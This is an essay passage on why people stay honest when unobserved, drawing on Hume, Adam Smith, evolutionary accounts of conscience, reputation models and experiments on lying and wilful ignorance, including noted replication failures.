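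Social scientists call a rule that someone has adopted in this way an internalized norm. A person follows such a rule because breaking it feels wrong, whatever others would do. A perfect ring would rid Epicurus' thief of his fear of discovery, but a thief who was ashamed of the theft itself would still feel ashamed.

### Hume's sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asks whether a man who cares about his own happiness does best to practise every virtue. He thinks the answer is usually an obvious yes. People call heavy drinking a vice only because it harms the drinker, nobody enjoys being unwelcome company, and kindness is pleasant to feel. Justice is the one doubtful case. No society could survive without respect for property, but a single theft does society little damage and may make the thief much richer.

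The "sensible knave", such as a bookkeeper who steals a small sum every month, agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but takes advantage of all the exceptions. Morris and Singpurwalla suggest that the knave puts Hume in a more interesting predicament than Hobbes's, because Hume sets justice apart from the other virtues.

Hume answers that an honest man hates treachery too much for any profit to win him over. To be happy, such a man needs peace of mind, a sense of integrity and a satisfactory review of his own conduct. He also often sees knaves fail. They mean to cheat only a little and in secret, then meet a temptation too large to resist and lose everyone's trust. The ring would save them from exposure, but Hume thinks that even a knave who is never caught is a dupe. The knave has given up a character he could respect for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures,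 such as conversation, study, health and the beauty of nature, cost nothing.

The knave can reply that he enjoys conversation and study as much as anyone, and that stolen money buys him more time for both. He lacks only a clear conscience, and he does not miss it. Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will convince him. Someone whose heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy has lost an important motive for honesty, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly.

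One could still tell the knave that he would be happier with a conscience, if he could acquire one. Earlier in the same section, Hume imagines a man with full power to shape his own character and asks what desire he would build his happiness on. Hume recommends benevolence, which is pleasant to feel whatever one's fortune and pleasant to look back on. This is a good argument for kindness but a weaker one for justice, because a man designing his own character could give himself warm feelings for everyone he meets and still leave out any reluctance to cheat a bank.

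### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume relies on the honest man's reluctance to cheat, and his friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), explains how people come to feel it. Smith imagines a man who grows up entirely alone. He would no more think about whether his character is beautiful or ugly than about whether his face is, because he has no mirror for either. Other people provide the mirror, since he can see from their expressions and behaviour when they share his feelings and when his feelings disgust them. He begins to examine his conduct as they would, and so divides himself into two people, one who judges and one who is judged.

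Real neighbours can be ignorant or biased, so Smith's judge is an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who is fair and knows the facts. A person approves of what he did if he can sympathise with his motives when he looks at them as this spectator would.

Smith also distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. He says people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely". A woman who paints her face can take little pride in compliments on her complexion, and when others praise a man for something he did not do, they are praising somebody else. A person can also take real comfort in a good deed that no one will ever hear about. Smith thinks that people who wanted only praise would learn to fake virtue and hide their vices, as Adeimantus' clever young man has. The ring would give that young man everything he wants, but it could not help someone who wants to deserve praise.

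Smith then discusses a case much like the ring. A man has committed a terrible crime, is certain that nobody will ever know, and has even persuaded himself that there is no God to punish him. Smith says the man will still feel enough horror and remorse to embitter his whole life, because he knows how people would look at him if they knew. Some murderers whom nobody suspected have confessed, hoping to die with other people's forgiveness, so their remorse must have been worse to them than the gallows.

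Such confessions do not show how common remorse is, since murderers who felt none had no reason to come forward. Smith says that thieves and highwaymen often feel no remorse and regard hanging as bad luck. Like Hume, he describes what keeps some people honest and admits that others lack it.

### How people come to care about rules

Smith wrote that nature gave people the desire to deserve approval because they were made for society. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers an evolutionary explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that children learn their community's customs largely by copying, and prefer to copy people who are successful or respected. Because communities punished rule-breakers, people who learned the rules quickly and came to care about them did better than people who had to work out each time whether they could safely break one.

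Children pick up norms early. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple made-up game. When a puppet then played it differently, many of the children objected, although the puppet's mistake did them no harm. They treated the way an adult had played as the way people ought to play. But a child who corrects a puppet may still break the rule himself when he is alone.

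The economist Herbert Gintis, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), asks how evolution could favour a conscience that makes people act against their own interests. He argues that a general ability to internalize norms brings a person more benefit than loss. Suppose someone who readily absorbs what his parents teach him gains 10 units of benefit from rules about hygiene and hard work, and loses 3 from a rule against cheating strangers. He is still 7 units better off than someone who absorbs nothing. A person who absorbed only the useful rules would gain the full 10, but a child cannot easily tell which rules those are.

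If Gintis is right, evolution explains why a ring-bearer would feel guilty, but that alone gives him no reason to ignore the guilt. Evolution also explains why people can count, and this is no reason to doubt their sums. The theory cannot show that the guilt is justified either, because people can internalize unjust rules as easily as just ones. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because everyone around him has taught him that it is stealing. Smith could reply that an impartial spectator would also see the matter from Jim's side, whereas Huck's conscience reflects the views of his neighbours, who are not impartial.

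### Adding conscience to the model

The simple model of the choice compares the gain g with pL, the expected loss from being caught. Let c be what cheating costs a person in conscience. He now cheats when

g > pL + c.

The ring reduces p to zero but doesn't change c. If c is 150, a ring-bearer refuses a gain of 100 and takes a gain of 500. Hume's knave has a c of zero, so nothing in the model changes for him. Hume's honest man has a c larger than any gain on offer.

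Conscience and external checks add up, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. Suppose the loss from being caught (L) is 1,000, the chance of being caught (p) is 0.1, and the weight of a man's conscience (c) is 150. He will refuse any gain up to 250. His neighbours may have watched him turn down 200 many times, but he would take it once he had the ring, because only the 150 from conscience would remain.

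The number c measures how strongly conscience restrains a person, but not why he holds back. If a pill could remove guilt as the ring removes witnesses, someone who leaves a purse alone only to avoid feeling guilty would take the pill and steal the purse. A person who leaves it alone because it belongs to someone else would have no reason to take the pill, even though he too would feel guilty if he stole. Prichard and McDowell would say that only the second person understands why he should not steal.

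In real people, c surely rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Smith says that people feel shame about minor improprieties and horror about great crimes. If c were the same for every wrong, a man who would not steal 100 from a millionaire would commit murder for 500. Suppose instead that c is one and a half times the harm. Then c is 150 for stealing 100 and 750 for stealing 500, so the man refuses to do either. He would still take something if its owner valued it at less than two-thirds of what it was worth to him.

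The economist Uri Gneezy tested this in *Deception* (2005). One student sent another a message about which of two options would pay the receiver more. The receiver never learned the actual payments, so he could not discover a lie.

| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

Fewer people lied when the lie did more harm, as one would expect if c grows with the harm. But more of them lied when the gain and the harm were both $10 than when both were $1, so for some senders c grew more slowly than the stakes. The experiment cannot show what people would do for a kingdom, because its stakes were at most $10.

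### What acts tell a person about himself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), offer an explanation of where part of c comes from. People do not know their own motives perfectly, and later they remember what they did better than what they felt. So they learn what sort of people they are partly from their actions, as an observer would. Economists call this self-signalling. A person who wants to think of himself as honest then has a reason not to steal even when he is alone, because he would know that he had stolen.

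Suppose a man finds a wallet with the owner's name inside and thinks it equally likely that he is an honest or a dishonest sort of person. He believes that honest people keep such a wallet one time in ten and dishonest people six times in ten. If he keeps it, the probability that he is honest falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

If he returns it, the same calculation gives 0.69. If being sure of his honesty is worth 200 to him, he loses 200 times the difference, or about 110, by keeping the wallet.

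Now suppose the wallet has no name in it, so finding the owner would be a lot of trouble. The man thinks that even honest people keep such a wallet half the time, and dishonest people seven times in ten, so he now learns much less about himself by keeping it.

| Wallet | Chance he is honest if he keeps it | Chance he is honest if he returns it | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name inside | 0.14 | 0.69 | 110 |
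| No name | 0.42 | 0.63 | 42 |

The missing name has reduced this part of c by more than half. The owner, however, loses just as much either way.

The table also shows a difference between this theory and Smith's. Smith's wise man wants to be honest, and falsely believing that he was would not satisfy him. The man with the wallet only wants to believe he is honest, so he benefits from anything that hides the truth from him. He could be quite dangerous with the ring if he found good excuses.

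### Excuses

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, an idea they called self-concept maintenance. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) describe the trio's best-known experiment in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Participants searched grids for numbers that added up to exactly 10, and two of them, chosen at random, would get $10 for each grid they said they had solved. Some kept the page with the grids, so nobody could check their claims. Among these, participants who had first tried to list ten books they had read at school claimed 4.22 grids on average, while those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. People who had to hand in the page solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written. Thinking about moral rules seemed to have stopped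 the cheating.

Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, using a procedure that the original researchers approved. In the main analysis, people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than the others (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In 2024 the journal that published the 2008 paper attached an expression of concern about whether its results could be replicated. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), journals have retracted two of Ariely's other papers over concerns about fabricated or altered data, the second in September 2026.

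The claim that a reminder of moral rules raises c is no longer reliable. It could still be true that people limit their cheating to protect their opinion of themselves, but this broader idea needs support from other experiments.

Some of that support comes from studies of how people choose between rules of fairness. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports an experiment by James Konow in which two people each filled ten envelopes, but one was paid more per envelope by chance. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average. When these better-paid people next divided the earnings of two strangers in the same position, they had nothing to gain but still gave more, on average, to the better-paid stranger. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally. The first group seem to have persuaded themselves that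 higher pay deserved a larger share, though they may simply have identified with the stranger who was in their old position.

An experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez produced a similar result. One person could offer another an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in his own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most people in both roles thought the $8–$2 split was unfair. But 81 per cent of those who made the offers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51 per cent of those who received them.

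### Choosing not to know

A person can also protect his good opinion of himself by not finding out whom he is hurting. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked people to choose how much money they and an anonymous stranger would receive. In the basic version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid them $5 each. Spiekermann reports that 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

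Other participants knew what they would get but not what the stranger would get. The payments were equally likely to follow either of two versions.

| | Chooser gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

They could click a button to find out, for free, which version applied. Even so, 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of these chose A. Of those who clicked and found that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 per cent chose it.

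Someone who chooses A without looking can say that it is no worse for the stranger than B, since the stranger gets $3 on average either way. But if he had looked and chosen whichever option was better for the stranger, the stranger would have been sure to get $5, which is $2 more than that average, and his own average would have been only 50 cents lower, at $5.50 instead of $6.

A person who cared only about how the money was divided would always click, because he would need to know the version to get the division he wanted. Kuang, Dana and Weber conclude that many of the people who chose the fair option in the basic version did so because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others. The ring would remove only the concern about appearing unfair to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the experiment, got the same result with a double-blind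 design, which makes it less likely that people were merely trying to impress the experimenters.

Spiekermann mentions another interpretation, that some people may sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. If so, they are following a lenient rule, not making excuses. That would explain why they choose A when they cannot know the version. The interpretation is less convincing when they can find out with one click, and Spiekermann thinks people ought to look for such information when it is easy to get.

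The finding has held up much better than the one about the Ten Commandments. In the 14 studies counted by Grossman and Hua (2025) in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) avoided the information. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, analysed 33,603 decisions from a wider set of experiments. On average, 40 per cent of people avoided the information, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it. They think the evidence fits the idea that people look for excuses in order to keep a good opinion of themselves.

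But the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 studies. Grossman and Hua report that it fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and further still when the computer showed the payments unless they opted out. Some people probably do not notice the button. A few avoid the information so that it will not tempt them to be selfish.

A man with the ring who wanted to keep his good opinion of himself could steal purses without checking whose they were, and tell himself that the owners were probably rich. The Lydian shepherd could hardly excuse killing the king in a similar way, because the harm to the king was obvious.

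### Whether a conscience lasts

So far c has been a fixed number for each person and each wrong. If upbringing fixes it for good, as it usually fixes a person's native language, a man whose parents raised him well can safely wear the ring for life. But c may depend on other people continuing to approve and disapprove of him, in which case it will fall once he can hide from them.

Smith gives the first view some support when he says that habit and experience teach people to see things from an impartial position so easily that they hardly notice doing it. A better argument is that someone with a strong conscience will want to keep it. If he hates theft, he does not want to stop minding it, so he will avoid whatever might weaken his conscience. If conscience usually weakens through wrongdoing, the decline has to start with an act he still believes is wrong. As long as c is larger than any gain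 he encounters, he never commits the first theft.

A man whose c is 150 has no such protection, because he will take 500 when he can. Suppose each theft then reduces c by a tenth. After four thefts it is about 98, and he will take the 100 he used to refuse. Smith describes this kind of decline when he says that a person habitually guilty of a disgraceful action hardly ever feels the disgrace. Self-signalling predicts it too. The man who kept the wallet with a name in it now thinks there is only a 0.14 chance that he is honest. If he finds another and keeps it, his loss of self-regard will be equivalent to about 49 instead of 110, because he already thinks less of himself.

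The best argument that conscience needs other people also applies to someone who has never stolen anything. Hume thinks that moral feelings would probably become lethargic in solitude, and that conversation and other people's praise and blame rouse them. He also thinks people need the approval of others to "prop" their own "tottering judgment". Smith, despite what he says about habit, thinks that the imagined spectator often needs a real one to wake him. He says that people who are alone make too much of the good they have done and the injuries they have suffered. A lonely man might therefore go on hating injustice but come to believe that the world owes him a great deal, so that taking a purse no longer seems unjust to him. His conscience cannot prevent this change, because he does not notice it.

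A ring-bearer can take off the ring and talk to his neighbours, so he is not usually alone. But they do not know what he does when he wears it, so their approval may make him more confident in his judgment even when it is wrong. People who have lived entirely alone, such as castaways and hermits, grew up among others and usually either hoped to see them again or believed that God was watching. An uploaded mind might have neither that hope nor that belief, and its isolation could last much longer than a human life.

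## The answer from reputation

Adeimantus complained that fathers tell their sons to be just for the sake of a good reputation. Some biologists and psychologists think reputation matters even more than those fathers supposed, because humans would not have the moral feelings they have if a good reputation had never been useful.

This view is about evolution: people have moral feelings because ancestors who had them won the trust of others and left more descendants. It is easily confused with the more cynical view that people do good in order to look good. That view is about motives, and it implies that a man who returns a purse is thinking, perhaps secretly, of what others will say about him.

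Parental love shows how the claim about evolution can be true when the claim about motives is false. Natural selection favoured parents who loved their children, because more of those children survived. But a mother who sits up all night with a sick child does so because she wants the child to get better, not because she wants to spread her genes. In the same way, a man may return a purse only because its owner will miss it, even if he would not care about the owner if such concern had never benefited his ancestors.

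The two claims lead to different predictions about what a man wearing the ring will do. A man who does good only to look good will start stealing as soon as he trusts the ring to hide him, while a man who cares about a purse's owner still has the same reason not to take it.

### When a good name pays

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes cooperation as giving up some of one's reproductive potential to help another. Evolution can favour this when the recipient is a relative, who shares some of the helper's genes, or a friend who will help in return. It is harder to explain why anyone helps a stranger they will not meet again.

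In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity, one explanation for why people help strangers. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a record of helping others. The stranger may never repay the helper, but third parties who hear of the help will treat the helper better.

Suppose that a helper loses 2 points and the person helped gains 10. Everyone in a village helps anyone they don't know to be a cheat, and each person has one chance to help and one occasion to need help. A helper loses 2 and gains 10, ending up with 8. A cheat loses nothing because he never helps. If q is the chance that the person he asks for help knows his record and refuses, he ends up with 10(1 − q) on average. When q is 0.5, he averages 5 and would have done better to help. When q is 0.1, he averages 9 and does better by cheating. Helping and cheating do equally well when q is 0.2.

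In general, if c is the cost of helping and b the benefit, helpers do better than cheats when

b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b.

The condition is the simple model of crime again. A cheat gains c by refusing to help and loses b with probability q. (Here c no longer stands for conscience.)

The condition shows when helping can last, but not how it begins. A lone helper in a village of cheats loses 2 each time she helps a cheat she hasn't recognised, and nobody helps her in return. Villagers also need to know why someone refused to help. If a woman turns away a known cheat and her neighbours remember only that she refused, she gets a bad reputation for doing what keeps cheats in check. Some later models avoid this by having neighbours consider the record of the person she refused.

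The ring sets q to 0 for its wearer. He gets 10 by cheating and 8 by helping, so a good record no longer brings him anything he could not get without one.

A good reputation does not always go to just people. A robber who always shares the loot fairly could have an excellent reputation among robbers. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* that cooperation can benefit some people at the expense of others, as when soldiers help their own side harm the enemy. In a model described in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a joint project because this persuades others to trust them later. They don't care how much good the project does, and may contribute even if it does none, as with some displays of loyalty.

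### Haidt's case for Glaucon

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that Glaucon was right about human psychology. He thinks people care more about looking good than about being good. A society that wants its members to behave well should therefore make sure their reputations are always at stake.

Haidt takes some of his evidence from the psychologist Mark Leary, who studied people who said they did not care what others thought of them. They talked about themselves while a changing number supposedly showed how much an unseen listener wanted to meet them. When the number fell, their self-esteem fell too. Haidt also cites Philip Tetlock, who found that people who expect to explain a decision to others often look for a way to justify it rather than the truth. They think even-handedly only if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves,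 do not know what their audience believes, and expect it to be well informed.

Another of Haidt's examples is closer to the story of the ring. When a cashier gave people in an experiment too much money, only 20 per cent pointed out the mistake. When the cashier asked whether the amount was right, people could keep the extra only by lying, and 60 per cent gave it back.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 20 people in 100 are honest without being asked, another 40 are honest only when the alternative is a lie, and 40 lie. Glaucon could point to the 80 who say nothing at first, though some of them may not have noticed the mistake. But the middle 40 may not have been protecting their reputations. They may have disliked lying, or wanted to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

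The economists James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim ran an experiment, which Collins summarises in *Reputation*, that gives better evidence that people want to look good to others. One person divided money with another, but sometimes a computer made a low offer in his place, and the receiver could not tell which of them had made it. People chose the low offer themselves more often when the receiver was likely to blame the computer.

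Haidt also relies on Dan Ariely's claim that most people cheat a little when they can. This is the weakest part of his evidence, since twenty-five laboratories could not reproduce the best-known result of Ariely's cheating experiments. The rest is good evidence that many ordinary people behave worse when they have an excuse or somebody else to blame. It does not show that everyone would, and nobody in these experiments could gain more than a little money. Leary's result fits the claim about evolution better than the cynical one, because people who sincerely say they do not care what others think, but react anyway, are not consciously trying to look good.

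### Why the safest way to seem good may be to be good

Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard accept that reputation shaped human morality, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion from Haidt's. In "Moral Reputation" (2012) they argue that a person who is good only when others are watching has to judge correctly every time whether anyone is watching. People make mistakes about this, and if they are caught even once, others may remember it for years and tell everyone they know. Actually being good may therefore be the safest way to keep a good reputation.

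Suppose a man can gain 5 by cheating whenever he thinks he is alone, but he is wrong about being alone one time in a hundred. If being caught would lose him friends and partners worth 1,000 to him, his expected loss each time is 10, twice the gain. After he has cheated a hundred times, the chance that someone has caught him at least once is about 63 per cent. He would do better never to cheat, and a simple dislike of cheating would lead him to that choice without any calculation.

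Hobbes used similar reasoning to persuade the Foole, while Sperber and Baumard use it to explain why most people do not need persuading. Over many generations, people who disliked cheating in itself did better than people who tried to cheat only when it was safe. Honest people today have inherited that dislike and do not need to know why it was useful.

UCSB's *Evolution of Generosity* notes that travellers leave tips in cities far from home. For most of human history, people could seldom be sure that they would never see someone again. *Predictable and predictive emotions* suggests that natural selection may have favoured people who cooperated even when a meeting looked like the only one.

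Capraro, Jordan and Tappin (2020), in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?*, tested how far people's wish to do the right thing depends on an audience. Their 3,610 participants chose between giving the same small sum to three people, themselves included, and giving one of the others more. For half of the participants, the researchers labelled the equal division "fair", which made people more likely to choose it. Some participants knew that a partner in a later game would see their choice before deciding how much money to entrust to them, while others knew their choice was private. The label's effect on the private group was 74 per cent as large as its effect on the observed group.

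The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, which suggests that the wish to be fair does not depend mainly on an audience. But the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, such as that between an effect of 15 percentage points in private and one of 24 in public, and only a few cents were at stake.

Sperber and Baumard's argument works best for small temptations. If the man who misjudges one occasion in a hundred could gain 50 instead of 5, he would do better on average by cheating. Explaining why anyone resists large temptations requires another benefit of honesty.

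### Frank on feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger, guilt and love commit people to acting against their immediate interests. This commitment benefits them if other people can see it.

Frank illustrates the role of anger with a man who owns a $200 briefcase. If a thief takes it, the owner can recover it only by spending a day in court, which will cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that the owner always acts in his own interest can steal the briefcase safely. But if the thief can see that the owner would be angry enough to go to court despite the loss, he will leave it alone.

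Guilt works in a similar way. A shop owner needs a manager for a branch in a distant city, where the manager could steal without being caught. She will pay well for someone who would feel too guilty to steal. An honest manager loses the money he could have stolen, but he gets a job that nobody would give to a cheat. This works only if the owner can tell that he is honest. Gauthier's argument also depended on people being able to read one another's characters, and Frank explains how they might do it. Most people cannot deliberately blush or move all the muscles that show grief, so some signs of emotion are hard to fake.

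Cheats may still be able to fake honesty, even if it is difficult. *Cooperating to show that you care* states that, for a signal to be honest, sending it must be worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. A hungry chick gets more from a meal than a full chick does, so begging can be a reliable sign of hunger. An honest face is a reliable sign only if cheats cannot easily learn to imitate it, and the more people trust honest faces, the more a cheat gains by learning. Frank expects some cheats to survive, because people become less careful when almost everyone they meet is honest.

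Experiments on whether people can spot cheats have given mixed results. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before each decided whether to cooperate, and found that the strangers predicted one another's choices better than chance. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, students who had just talked in groups of three could not tell which of the others would defect against them. If the second result is typical, Frank's theory applies better to old friends than to new acquaintances.

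When the wearer takes off the ring to apply for a job, the employer can see his face, so his tendency to feel guilt could still win him the manager's position, as it did before. Once he has the job, though, that tendency only stops him from emptying the till.

### Cooperating without looking

A person can also show that she is trustworthy by how she makes a decision. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. You are pleased if he agrees at once, but suspicious if he first asks how many pages it has. Even if he then says yes, you know that his help depends on how much work is involved.

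They model this with a two-player game. In each round the first player receives an envelope containing a note of how much she could gain in that round by betraying her partner. She can open the envelope or leave it shut, and then she cooperates or defects. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to stay. If he stays, there is some chance of another round.

Here is one version, with invented numbers:

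- Cooperation is worth 10 to her and 5 to her partner in each round.
- Nine times in ten the temptation is small, and she gets 20 by defecting. One time in ten it is large, and she gets 500.
- Her partner loses 60 whenever she defects.
- If he stays, there is a 0.9 chance of another round, so a relationship that neither of them ends lasts ten rounds on average.

A lasting relationship is therefore worth 100 to her. That is more than a small temptation but much less than a large one. If she opens the envelope and finds 500, she gains by taking it and losing her partner. The partner can work this out. If she opens envelopes and defects only when the temptation is large, he averages

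0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5

in each round. He would rather have no partner at all, so he leaves as soon as he sees her open an envelope, even if she goes on to cooperate.

The table shows her average total against two kinds of partner.

| What she does | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 100 | 100 |
| Looks, and always cooperates | 10 | 100 |
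| Looks, and defects when the temptation is large | 59 | 311 |
| Always defects | 68 | 68 |

She does best by opening every envelope and waiting for the 500 if her partner ignores whether she looks. But if her partner watches for it, she does best never to look. She then misses the 500 when it comes, but she keeps a relationship worth 100.

To write the condition in general, let a be what she gets by cooperating in a round and w the chance of another round. The relationship is then worth a/(1 − w), which is 10/0.1 here. Let s be the small temptation, h the large one, and m the chance that the temptation is small. Cooperating without looking is stable when

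a/(1 − w) ≥ ms + (1 − m)h.

With these numbers the right side is 18 + 50, or 68, so the condition holds. Because looking would end the relationship anyway, she can't pick the best moment to betray her partner and has to compare the relationship with the average temptation. For someone who looks and still always cooperates, the relationship must be worth more than the largest temptation, but here it is worth only 100 and the largest temptation is 500.

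The distinction does not always matter. If the large temptation were only 50, she would lose by taking it, and her partner would not care whether she looked. He also would not care much if he lost only 20 from a betrayal, because he would still come out ahead on average.

Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, whether by evolution or by learning. Cooperating without looking often took over, though in other runs everyone ended up defecting. They do not claim that people plan this strategy; those who have it may simply feel that it is wrong to look. Similarly, McDowell's virtuous person gives no weight to the money in a stranger's purse.

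In a variation of the game, the player who opens the envelope also learns how likely another round is. The researchers suggest that people may have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them even when nobody is. Someone who checks whether he is wearing the ring before deciding what to do with a purse is like a player who opens the envelope. The biologist Robert Trivers gave the basic idea in 1971, when he wrote that people should distrust anyone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead him to cheat when he is unlikely to be caught.

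The model differs from Frank's account in what a cheat must be unable to do. Frank's critics objected that a person could sincerely love someone today and still desert them tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while seeming not to, which they think is realistic because people who are calculating hesitate and ask questions. But a person who learned to calculate without showing it would get 311 in the example instead of 100. If a ring also hid her betrayals and her partner never left, she would defect in every round and average 680.

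### Whether people look less when others are watching

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea. Participants first decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves. In the first experiment, they could find out the exact cost before deciding or help without knowing it. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Some participants knew that others would see how they decided as well as what they decided.

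In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers did behave in a more trustworthy way. *Reputation improves for those who give without calculation* (Hathaway, 2016) quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that being uncalculating brings "reputational benefits".

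The results support both claims about reputation, for different people. Someone who looks up the cost only when nobody can see him is pretending, and he would look it up if he had the ring. But if everyone who avoided looking in public were pretending, observers could learn nothing from it.

The evidence has since weakened. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one central result from each of 26 online experiments, including this one. Their repeat of this experiment used 1,826 participants, against 735 in the original, and did not find a significant effect in the same direction. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Holzmeister and colleagues note that they tested only one result from each paper,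 so a paper's other findings may still hold.

A second piece of support for the model has also weakened. Hoffman and colleagues used it to explain a 2012 finding by Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak that people seemed more cooperative when they decided quickly. Several laboratories repeated that experiment for a *Registered Replication Report*. Among people who obeyed the time limits, fast deciders gave about 10 percentage points more than slow ones. But people who manage to decide in time may differ from people who do not, and when the researchers included everyone, the results were consistent with time pressure having no effect. The model shows how a habit of not calculating could benefit the people who have it, but the experiments have not established that people's habits arose this way.

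### Motives that outlast their rewards

If moral feelings evolved because they earned people a good reputation, a man who finds the ring tomorrow will still have them. He grew up among observers, as his ancestors did for many thousands of years. The ring changes what he gains from honesty, but it does not by itself change what he wants. He may still dislike theft, just as people still like the taste of sweeteners that give them no energy.

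However, nothing now rewards his dislike of theft. That may make little difference in his lifetime if he inherited the dislike. If he learned it because other people rewarded honesty with trust, it may weaken as he learns that theft is safe and profitable. Hoffman and colleagues' simulations cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because the same equations describe both evolution and learning.

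Even an inherited dislike could disappear over many generations. Suppose everyone in the village had a ring, and people left descendants in proportion to what they gained. While cheats are rare, they get about 10 and helpers about 8, so the ratio of cheats to helpers grows by about a quarter each generation. If one villager in a hundred were a cheat at the start, cheats would be the majority in fewer than twenty generations.

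Where a motive came from is different from what a person now wants, so this does not show, as a cynic may claim, that honesty was only ever a way of getting other people's trust. Parental love evolved because it helped parents' biological children to survive, but it would be absurd to tell adoptive parents that they do not really love their child. Hoffman and colleagues say the same about altruism. In their model, a person can do good without expecting any reward, and would do it even if there were none.

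The origin of a motive also does not show that it is weak. Parents have run into burning houses for their children. In the envelope model, a partner values someone because she will not betray him even when the temptation is large, so a motive that gave way to large temptations would not have earned his trust.

If the model is right, a ring-bearer would best resist temptations that are rare and do great harm. A temptation can be enormous without making it worthwhile to look, provided that such temptations are rare enough to keep the average low. Yielding must also do great harm, because otherwise partners would not mind a person who looked. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect people to refuse even to consider acts such as selling a child or betraying their country, though they add that nobody has yet shown that taboos follow this pattern. A ring-bearer might be horrified by the idea of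 killing a king for his throne, which is a rare temptation and does great harm, but still keep a cashier's extra change, which does little.

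## What people do when they cannot be caught or punished

Glaucon predicted that anyone with the ring would do wrong. Researchers cannot test this directly, but several have let people lie for money in private, left strangers' wallets with them, or studied how they behaved when the law could not punish them. These studies are relevant only to Glaucon's claim about psychology, and mostly to whether people stay honest and follow rules.

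### A die rolled in private

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) describes a simple method that has produced much of the evidence. The experimenters gave each student in a Zurich computer laboratory a die and asked them to roll it, remember the number and enter it on a screen. Students who reported a number from 1 to 5 received that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents, and those who reported a 6 received nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited students to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not prove what a student had first rolled.

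Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied. But a fair die shows each number one time in six, so about 16.7 per cent of an honest group would claim each payment. The 389 students who took part for the first time in the basic version claimed these amounts:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
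| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The students who reported a 6, which paid nothing, were presumably honest, since lying could only have helped them. An honest person has a one-in-six chance of rolling a 6, so the 6.4 per cent who reported one should be about a sixth of all the honest students. That puts the share who would have been honest whatever they rolled at 6 × 6.4, or about 39 per cent.

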